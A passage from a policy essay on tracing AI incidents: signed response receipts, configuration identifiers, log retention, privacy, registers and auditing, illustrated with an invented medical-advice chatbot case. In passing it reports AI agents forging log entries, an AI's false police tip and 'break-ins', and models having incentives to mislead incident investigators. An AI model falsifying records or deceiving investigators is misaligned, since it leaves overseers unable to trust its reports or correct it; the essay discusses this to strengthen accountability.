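A signature can show who issued a receipt and that nobody has changed it since. *AEX* (2026) proposes adding a signed receipt to ordinary API responses, with further signed receipts if an intermediary alters the request or the answer. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) covers gateways, which pass customers' requests to AI providers. A gateway chooses the provider and also writes the records that explain and bill that choice. In the paper's design, the customer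 authorizes certain models and fallbacks in advance. Software in a protected part of the server, separate from the gateway's administration, enforces those limits and signs an account of what happened. The prototype completed 30 live requests. Neither design can show that the provider behind the API recorded the right checkpoint.

### Incident entries

An incident entry cites the receipt, describes the harm, and gives the cause that investigators consider most likely and how confident they are in it. In the Harbor case, several things had to happen for the chatbot to cause the bleeding, and the evidence for some is much stronger than for others, so the entry should state the investigators' confidence in each one separately.

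| Incident 2026-0412 | Assessment | Confidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Internal bleeding, in hospital from October 14 | Known | Hospital records |
| Source of the advice | Configuration B, receipt R-58213907 | Known | The answer's digest matches the daughter's copy |
| Cause of the wrong advice | The table timed out, and the new prompt no longer tells Harbor to give no drug advice without it | Probable | Reruns |
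| Effect on the man | He took ibuprofen because of the answer | Probable | His family's account |
| Effect of the ibuprofen | It caused the bleeding | Possible | Naranjo score of 4 |

In this invented case, the question is rerun 1,000 times under each of three conditions. B gives the dangerous answer 212 times when the table times out and once when the table works. A gives it 4 times when the table times out. The fault therefore seems to require both the timeout and the new prompt. If the company had logged only the prompt, its engineers might have rerun the question with the table working, seen one failure in 1,000 and concluded that the prompt was safe.

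The fields for harm and suspected cause resemble those in the template by Sidhu and colleagues, who also want later reports to build on the first. The entry adds the receipt citation and the separate confidence levels. It should keep earlier assessments and their dates because explanations change, as Anthropic's explanation of Claude's break-ins did.

Many reports will arrive without a receipt. The form should then ask for the account and the exact time so the company can look up the receipt. If the lookup fails, the field should read "unknown" rather than repeat the product name.

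### Is configuration B worse?

During the test week, the company receives 130 reports of bad medical advice. It traces 90 of them to configuration A, which handled 9 million conversations, and 40 to configuration B, which handled 1 million. A has more than twice as many reports as B, but B's rate is four times as high, at 40 per million conversations compared with 10 for A.

Chance could account for some of the difference. If the reports are independent, an approximate 95% interval for the ratio comes from multiplying and dividing it by

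$$\exp\left(1.96\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{90}+\tfrac{1}{40}}\right) \approx 1.45$$

The interval runs from about 2.8 to 5.8, so chance is a very poor explanation for B's higher rate. Its width depends on both report counts, mostly the smaller one. Another million conversations would narrow the interval mainly by adding reports.

Suppose the company can't look up missing receipts, and only a random fifth of the reports included them, 18 for A and 8 for B. The best estimate of the ratio is still 4, but the interval widens to between 1.7 and 9.2. The company can still conclude that B is worse, but it can't tell whether B is slightly or much worse.

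Missing receipts do more damage when they are not missing at random. If $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the shares of each configuration's reports that carry a receipt, then on average

$$\text{observed ratio} = \text{true ratio} \times \frac{q_B}{q_A}$$

For example, the company might have given the people testing B a new "report this answer" button that attaches the receipt automatically. Or B's users might mostly send screenshots from an old version of the app that doesn't show the code.

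| Which reports carry a receipt | A | B | Ratio of rates | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 90 | 40 | 4 | 2.8–5.8 |
| A random fifth | 18 | 8 | 4 | 1.7–9.2 |
| 20% of A's and 60% of B's | 18 | 24 | 12 | 6.5–22 |
| 20% of A's and 5% of B's | 18 | 2 | 1 | 0.2–4.3 |

With the new button, the interval doesn't include the true value of 4, and collecting more reports the same way would only narrow it around 12. With the old app, B looks no worse than A.

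An analyst who has only the 26 reports with receipts, and doesn't know why the other 104 lack them, can conclude very little. The ratio could be anywhere from 0.6, if all 104 came from A, to 56, if they all came from B. To narrow that range, the analyst can draw a random sample of the reports without receipts and find their configurations from the time and the account. In the new-button case, B accounts for only 16 of the 88 reports without receipts (18%), compared with 57% of the reports with them. Even a sample of 30 would probably reveal a gap that large.

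Even with complete receipts, incident reports would have some of the same biases as reports about medicines, such as those caused by publicity about one product or by differences between users. Random assignment deals with the differences between users, so the receipt includes the experiment arm to let analysts compare only people whom the company assigned at random.

The comparison also depends on the unit of exposure. If B's incident rate per conversation is four times A's, but conversations with B average 20 messages and those with A average 10, B's rate per message is only twice A's. The rate per conversation is closer to the risk a user faces in each conversation, while the rate per message is better for judging how often the model makes a mistake.

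A configuration with no reports may have had little use. If a third prompt were used in 20,000 conversations and had the same report rate as B, it would be expected to produce only 0.8 reports, and there would be a 45% chance of none. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey about robots, similarly warns that a lack of recorded harm may reflect limited use, cautious operators, incomplete reporting or chance.

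### Existing building blocks

OpenAI's system_fingerprint field resembles the configuration identifier. The company's guide *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) describes the field as identifying the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other options on OpenAI's servers. According to the guide, the value changes when OpenAI updates the numerical settings of its infrastructure, perhaps a few times a year, and whenever a developer changes the request parameters.

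The guide's example doesn't fit this description well. The fingerprint stayed the same when OpenAI changed the temperature and seed. OpenAI then ran one request five times at temperature zero, with the same seed and fingerprint, and got four different texts.

The fingerprint field has since become less useful. Ristea and Mavroudis found that some model names share fingerprints and that OpenAI's newer Responses API omits the field. OpenAI's *Chat*, the reference for the older interface, marks the field as deprecated, which normally means that developers should stop relying on it. OpenAI has also deprecated the seed setting. Microsoft documents the same fingerprint for its Azure service as a way to notice changes. Schmalbach explains in *What Is a System Fingerprint in LLM APIs?* that a new value shows that the provider reported a different setup, but not which part is different. An investigator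 would need a published list of what the fingerprint covers and the dates when each value was in use.

OpenAI has also begun to sell named combinations of a model and its surrounding software. On November 24, 2026, it released "model configurations" for healthcare, such as gpt-6.2-astra-healthcare. Each pairs a model with software for clinical questions and runs its web searches on a dedicated index of medical sources. Such a name identifies more of the system than a model name alone, but it includes no version for the software or the index, so answers from different months could come from different configurations under the same name.

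Model signing adapts a long-standing software practice. A developer computes digests of a model's files and signs the list with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the files are the ones the developer signed. This works well for open-weight models, which people download and run themselves. For Harbor, a signature could protect the weights entry in the manifest. But chatbot users can't inspect the files on the company's servers, so the signature alone doesn't show which files produced an answer.

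SPDX and CycloneDX are standard formats for listing the components of a piece of software, usually so that its users can check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. Both can describe AI models and datasets, including their versions and digests. A company could therefore write its manifest in either format instead of inventing a new one, and list the system prompt and filters as further components. Neither format has standard fields for the share of traffic a release received, and neither links a release to individual answers, so they can replace only the first of the four tables.

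An agent identifier is a label that an AI agent shows to the websites, people or other agents it deals with. One could have helped the Philadelphia police trace Claude's false tip. The label should include a receipt number as well as the agent's name, because thousands of agents may share a name. The software around the agent should attach the label, because an agent that writes its own can forge it, as OpenAI's agents forged log entries. Many web forms have no field for a label, so the website's owner would have to add one or read the label from the technical part of the request.

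### Too many configurations to count?

A large service can have too many configurations to compare their incident rates one by one. Suppose Harbor has three checkpoints, four system prompts, five effort levels, two versions of the filters and six serving builds, which makes 720 possible configurations. If 10 million conversations were spread evenly across them, each would get about 14,000. At A's rate of 10 reports per million, the average configuration would have 0.14 reports, too few for a useful comparison.

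Each configuration should have an identifier with several levels, so that analysts can count reports at whichever level has enough of them. An identifier might read H3.w12.p31.e2.f5.s881, for Harbor 3, checkpoint 12, prompt 31, effort level 2, filter version 5 and serving build 881. To compare checkpoints, an analyst adds up the conversations and reports whose identifiers begin with H3.w12, then does the same for H3.w13. With three checkpoints, each group has about 3.3 million conversations and, at A's rate, 33 reports. If checkpoint 12 looks bad, the analyst can divide its reports by prompt.

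Staff can understand the levels in a label such as H3.w12 and shorten it, and they can use the digest in the manifest to check whether two configurations with the same label are identical.

Truncating identifiers from the right groups reports only in the order in which the company wrote the levels. A faulty serving build might affect every checkpoint and prompt, so its reports would be scattered across the list. The manifest has a separate field for each part, so the analyst can also group reports by serving build alone.

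Grouping can hide a fault when it affects only a small share of traffic, as Claude's routing error did at first. When complaints show no clear pattern, engineers can test a sample of answers from each serving build instead of waiting for enough incident reports. They should also expect false alarms. The parts in the Harbor example have 20 values between them, and testing each at a 5% significance threshold would flag about one even if nothing were wrong.

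If two parts of a deployment always change together, no identifier can separate their effects. For example, Claude Opus 4.7's first users in Claude Code got the new weights and a length limit in the prompt at the same time. A company can avoid this problem by changing one part at a time. If it can't wait, it can randomly assign users the old or new version of each part, so that all four combinations of weights and prompt have users.

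Storage is a smaller obstacle. A receipt like the one above might take 500 bytes. If each of Harbor's 10 million weekly conversations has ten requests, the receipts total about 50 gigabytes a week, which would fit on an ordinary laptop. Full inputs and outputs take much more space and raise harder privacy questions, but the four tables need only their digests.

### A minimum version for a small deployer

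A clinic that builds a chatbot on another company's API can't see the weights or the serving stack. It can still keep a small version of all four tables:

- For the manifest, a numbered text file with the exact model name, the system prompt, the settings and the versions of any tools. A new number goes with every change.
- For the deployment log, one line per change with the time in UTC, and a count of conversations per day for each number.
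- For each request, the file's number, the time, the provider's request ID and the model name that the provider returned.
- For incidents, a spreadsheet with the request ID, the harm, the suspected cause and a column for "known", "probable", "possible" or "unknown".

The clinic can do this with existing tools. The open-source library from Ojewale and colleagues writes each event as one line in a text file and adds the hash chain automatically. It can also save digests of requests and responses, so the log need not contain patients' words. OpenAI's API lets developers attach up to 16 labels of up to 512 characters each to a request, so the clinic can include its file number there. OpenAI's *Create a model response* also documents an option for calling a saved prompt by its ID and version.

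Where the clinic lacks information, it should write "held by provider" and keep the request ID. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that organizations link their records through signed references, without sharing full logs. Until providers offer such references, the request ID is the best substitute. If a patient is harmed, the clinic can send the ID to the provider and ask which checkpoint, filters and serving build handled that request.

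The clinic should choose a dated snapshot over an alias where it can. Chishti and colleagues tested Claude through its website, where they could record only the visible model name and the time, and they say that providers rarely expose version identifiers. A clinic that cannot see the version identifier can run the same 20 questions several times each morning and save the answers. If a patient later complains about advice from a particular day, staff can at least compare that morning's answers with those from the week before.

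## Who keeps the record, who may read it and for how long

A clinic that sends its provider a request ID gets an answer only if the provider still has the matching log. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* divides responsibility for securing AI systems among developers, inference providers (which host and run models), deployers (which offer models or applications to the public) and users. After an incident, each of the four has different evidence.

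Suppose the man in the Harbor case had used a pharmacy's app to ask about ibuprofen. The pharmacy built the app's chatbot on Harbor 3 and rents the model through a cloud host.

| Party | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| User | A screenshot, the date, the medical history | Everything behind the screen |
| Deployer (the pharmacy) | The conversation, the system prompt, its tool logs | The weights, the serving build, the host's filters |
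| Cloud host | The request log, the serving build and, for a while, the text | The medical outcome, the model's training history |
| Developer | The weights, the release history, complaints from other customers | The conversation |

The man asks his question on October 7 and enters the hospital on October 14. His daughter complains to the pharmacy on November 3. The pharmacy finds the conversation, but its software never saved the host's request ID. The pharmacy writes to the host on November 10, four days after the host's 30-day log for October 7 expired. The developer can list the checkpoints it sent to the host that autumn, but it can't tell which one answered the man.

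Neither gap is unusual. Amazon Web Services (2026) lists prompt logs and model version history among the records that customers lack, and warns that evidence nobody collected before an incident does not exist. Who should collect this evidence is also unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, leaves the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users to future work.

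### Retention periods

The periods below come from OpenAI's API documentation and four Anthropic pages: *How long do you store my organization’s data?* (for business customers), *How long do you store my data?* (for consumers), *API and data retention*, and a help page on zero-retention agreements.

| Service | Prompts and answers | What the company may keep longer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs; some features save conversations until the customer deletes them | Whatever the law requires or OpenAI needs to prevent harm |
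| Anthropic API | 30 days | Text that breaks its usage policy for 2 years, safety scores for 7, feedback for 5 |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | The same, plus de-identified chats for up to 5 years if the user allows training |
| Business customers' local Claude Code and Cowork sessions, in Anthropic's compliance service | 6 years by default | – |
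| Zero data retention, either company | Nothing after the request is complete | Anthropic: safety-classifier results. OpenAI: images that may show child sexual abuse |

A provider may also keep a business's records for less time than the business expects. OpenAI keeps enterprise customers' compliance logs for 30 days, so a company that needs them for longer has to download them regularly.

A thirty-day retention period suits abuse monitoring, the purpose of OpenAI's log, but harm often takes longer to surface. Anthropic took 72 days to find Claude's false police tip in its own test logs, and the Raines sued more than four months after their son's death.

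The longer retention periods also cover the wrong cases for this purpose. Anthropic keeps text for two years if its classifiers flag it, but they probably wouldn't flag a calm, polite and wrong answer about ibuprofen, so that text would be deleted after a month. A user can prevent this by clicking the thumbs-down button, because Anthropic keeps data attached to feedback for five years, but few people who later turn out to have been harmed will have known to do so.

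### Privacy and zero retention

People tell chatbots about their health and their marriages, and a larger archive of these conversations is more attractive to hackers. EU data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, with exceptions that include legal claims. Privacy controls can also slow a company's own investigation, as they did at Anthropic in 2025.

Most of a receipt contains no conversation, though. Harbor's company could delete the text after 30 days and keep the time, the request number and the configuration identifier for years. The digest of the user's question is the risky entry, because a short question is as easy to guess as a short entry in the manifest. The software could again add a secret random string, save the string in the user's copy of the chat and then delete the company's copy of the string. The company could no longer recover the question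 by guessing, but the daughter could still prove that her copy was genuine.

A receipt would still show that someone's account used a health chatbot on a Wednesday afternoon. The company could cut the link to the account when it deletes the text, but then it couldn't help a person who had lost the receipt number. It seems better to let users make that choice than to set a general rule.

Ezell and colleagues would go further and have companies keep complete logs for an initial period, and longer if an investigation needs them. They also suggest starting with a longer period for agents that help with financial decisions or have access to users' accounts. This is difficult because the riskiest uses are often the most private. Incident reports could contain redacted logs.

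Some business customers don't let the provider keep any of their text, and in 2026 providers competed over this. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, from June 9 even these customers had to accept 30 days of retention to use Claude Mythos 5, Claude Fable 5 and later models of similar ability. Anthropic's reason was that some attacks, such as sending hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, are visible only across many requests. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced that automated checks would instead run on text that the customer stores or encrypts, and that OpenAI's staff would see only the category and severity of an alert. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) reported that companies were looking to open models for more control of their data. On November 23, Anthropic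 partly relented and let enterprise customers keep prompts and responses on their own servers, according to *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026).

Under zero retention, an incident can still be traced if the customer saves the text and its request ID. The provider can keep a receipt that contains none of the text, and the request ID links the receipt to the customer's copy. OpenAI already distinguishes customer content from "system data" such as metadata and usage statistics. A provider could make saving the text and ID a condition of zero retention for any customer whose product gives medical advice.

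The remaining problem is that OpenAI's design lets customers choose whether to share their text for an investigation, so the injured man would depend on the pharmacy's goodwill or on a court order.

### Trade secrets and lawsuits

Companies have reasons to hide parts of a configuration: a system prompt may contain months of work, and the details of a safety filter can help people get around it. But an incident entry usually needs to show only that a filter changed, not how it works. A stable code for each version would be enough for this, and also for the software versions that NHTSA redacts.

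Investigators of a serious case may need the contents too. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers admit them on site or build a special API that exposes more of the model than customers can see. On wider publication, Wei and Heim say that sharing details of security flaws carries risks, while sharing safety hazards is critical to learning. A phrase that gets past Harbor's filter is a detail of a security flaw, whereas the fact that Harbor gives drug advice when its interaction table times out is mostly a safety hazard.

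McGregor says companies share so few incidents because they fear lawsuits. That fear is harder to address. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that the details most useful for preventing the next incident, such as what engineers knew and when, are also the most useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor.

Wei and Heim studied reporting systems in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that one system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because the threat of a fine discourages voluntary reports. Aviation has separate systems for the two. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines, handed a voluntary reporting system to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. NASA can guarantee anonymity and offer some protection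 from liability, and Wei and Heim call the system the gold standard of its kind.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from an AI governance research group, recommends trying safe harbors, which would protect companies that report early and candidly. A safe harbor could easily protect too much. If it covered the logs, the daughter might lose the only evidence of which configuration advised her father. It would be better to protect the company's analysis and keep the automatic records available to courts. US law does something similar for air accidents. Courts hearing damages claims can't admit the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause, but they can admit its investigators' factual reports.

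Records can also help a defendant. OpenAI's list of accounts in its April 2025 test could show that Adam Raine never had the sycophantic update. But a company that expects its records to hurt it has a strong reason not to create them. This is a strong argument for another of GovAI's recommendations, that the law specify what data developers must preserve.

### Storage and retired models

Cost is the weakest of the objections, at least for ordinary chat. Harbor's receipts take up about 50 gigabytes a week, or 13 terabytes over five years. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing all five years would cost about $260 a month. If each request had 20 kilobytes of text, the full conversations would take up 520 terabytes and cost about $10,000 a month, which is still little for a service with 10 million conversations a week. Agent transcripts cost more to store, since one can run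 to millions of tokens. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* describes a common solution from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which is to keep recent logs searchable and move older ones to cheaper storage. The US federal baseline is to keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year.

Model weights are also cheap to store. A trillion parameters at one byte each take up one terabyte. Keeping the model running is expensive, because it ties up many chips and requires engineers to maintain old serving code.

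This is one reason companies retire models, and retirement stops most replays. A pharmacy that recorded which dated snapshot it used can't call that snapshot once the provider has switched it off. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise is valuable, but it doesn't give outsiders access to the models, and it covers only part of the configuration.

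Replaying an incident requires the weights, the rest of the configuration and the user's input, so it is possible only until one of them is deleted. If Anthropic keeps the weights for decades but deletes an API customer's prompt after 30 days, nobody can rerun that conversation on day 31 unless the customer or user has a copy. A rule that preserves only the weights would therefore achieve little. For serious incidents, the company should preserve all three as soon as it receives a credible report.

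### Open-weight models

Open-weight models avoid several of these problems. Anyone with the files can compute their hash to check which weights they have, and nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. A pharmacy that runs one on its own servers can replay the man's question years later if it also saved the prompt, the tools and the serving software.

Nobody can see all the deployments of an open-weight model. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that open weights make it harder for developers to observe incidents, so reporting should cover the whole deployment supply chain. If 40 companies run the same weights and each sees one case of bad drug advice, none of them has a reason to suspect the model. The developer may hear of none of the cases, and it has no count of conversations to compare them with. Download counts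 are a poor substitute, because one download may serve a hobbyist and another a national pharmacy chain.

Fine-tuning a model or storing it at lower precision also changes its hash, even if the modified copy behaves almost identically and has the same fault. Incident entries for open-weight models should therefore include the original model's hash, when the deployer knows it, as well as the modified copy's.

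Large hosts could report how many conversations they handled for each hash, which would give a minimum for exposure. These counts would leave out people who run models privately, and criminals, who will not file reports. For example, Matias and Zhang cite University of Toronto researchers who demonstrated in June 2026 that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

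### Arrangements for access

Most records now stay with the company, which hands them over if it wants to or has to. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) observe that companies now decide how, when and what to report after AI systems break out of their limits.

US agencies tried to improve on this in October 2026 with ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test advanced agents. The practices in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) include collecting and retaining evidence, notifying the government and sharing information publicly, and they cover near misses. According to Hoefer, they also include tamper-resistant logs and root-cause analysis. But the agencies define an incident as significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise its operator's limits or controls, so a chatbot's bad advice about ibuprofen would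 not qualify.

A confidential register run by a regulator would put reports from many companies in one place. The EU comes closest to this. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), companies that have signed the EU's code of practice must submit a first report within 2 to 15 days, updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolution, and must keep the documents for at least five years. The reports must describe the model's involvement and the root cause.

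The reporting threshold for such a register may exclude important cases, such as the attack on Hugging Face. California officials said the attack did not meet the state's threshold, according to GovAI, while LawAI, a legal research group, found it far from clear whether the laws of California, New York and Illinois required a report. GovAI would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. A regulator may also avoid asking for reports that could make it look bad, according to Wei and Heim, who note that agencies without regulatory power face less of this pressure.

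Independent investigators could examine incidents in more depth. The National Transportation Safety Board has no regulatory authority and lets outside experts and the companies involved take part in its investigations. This gives companies a reason to cooperate, because they get access to what investigators learn. GovAI recommends mandatory independent investigations of sufficiently serious AI incidents and near misses. The EU does not require such investigations, and OpenAI's notice to EU authorities about Hugging Face did not trigger one.

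OpenAI chose METR and Redwood Research to investigate that attack. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* stresses that METR's review was to cover specific questions, not the full root cause. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports criticism that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few such small organizations. An investigator with legal powers would not need a company's invitation. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in regulation.

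A public register could be much simpler. For each configuration, a company would publish a code, the product name, the start and end dates, a rounded number of conversations and the number of reported incidents. It would not have to reveal any prompts or conversations. Wei and Heim note that most top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, and a voluntary register might have the same gaps in company reporting. Many companies would resist publishing even rounded figures, because rivals would learn roughly how much use each release gets.

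| Arrangement | An injured user could learn | A researcher could learn | A regulator could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company keeps records and produces them on request | Which configuration answered, if the company agrees or a court orders it | What the company chooses to release | Whatever it has the power, and knows enough, to request |
| Confidential register | Perhaps only that a report exists | Totals, if the regulator publishes them | Patterns across companies, and rates if they also file usage figures |
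| Independent investigation | The probable cause, in a few serious cases | A detailed case study, except for what stays secret | The cause, and whether other companies should check for it |
| Public register with limited fields | Whether the product changed around the date of the answer | Approximate incident rates for each configuration | The same, plus discrepancies to pursue |

The man's case shows why these arrangements should be combined. National investigators are unlikely to look into one patient's bleeding, and US reporting laws don't cover it. His family would need the company to keep its receipts, and they would need a right to request the one for his conversation. A researcher would need the public register to find out whether other users of the same configuration had the same problem. Investigators would matter most for an incident on the scale of the attack on Hugging Face, where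 the explanation depends on logs too sensitive to publish.

### Detecting a false record

Splitting the records between four parties makes incidents harder to trace, but it also makes it harder for any one party to lie about what happened. If Harbor's developer claims it withdrew a checkpoint on October 5, the host's request log may show that the checkpoint was still answering on October 7. The pharmacy has its own log of the model names it received, and its bills should roughly match the traffic the host reports. Several companies would have to change their records in the same way to falsify the history convincingly.

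An auditor can also check the company's receipts against users' copies. Suppose the auditor collects copies from 100 randomly chosen users. If the company has altered 5% of its receipts since issuing them, the chance that all 100 match is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. If it has altered only 1%, the chance is 37%, and the auditor would need 299 receipts for a 95% chance of finding at least one mismatch. A company trying to hide a particular injury would alter far fewer receipts, but the injured person is the user most likely to have saved a copy.

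None of this detects a receipt that was false when the company issued it. To look for false receipts, an investigator can pick receipts at random, ask the company to rerun the recorded configurations under supervision, and test whether the new answers have the same distribution as the saved ones. This could expose a company that recorded one model and ran another, but it would probably miss a small difference, such as a filter that was down for ten minutes.

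The software that writes the record also has to be out of the AI system's reach. Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning can give models an incentive to mislead incident investigators, and that no reliable method exists to minimize this problem. OpenAI's agents had already falsified log entries in July 2026. Anthropic takes a similar precaution with its own staff, who cannot suppress or modify the log that records each time they read customers' retained conversations. The same kind of log could record changes to a configuration, and an outside organization could hold a copy that neither the company's employees nor its agents can edit.
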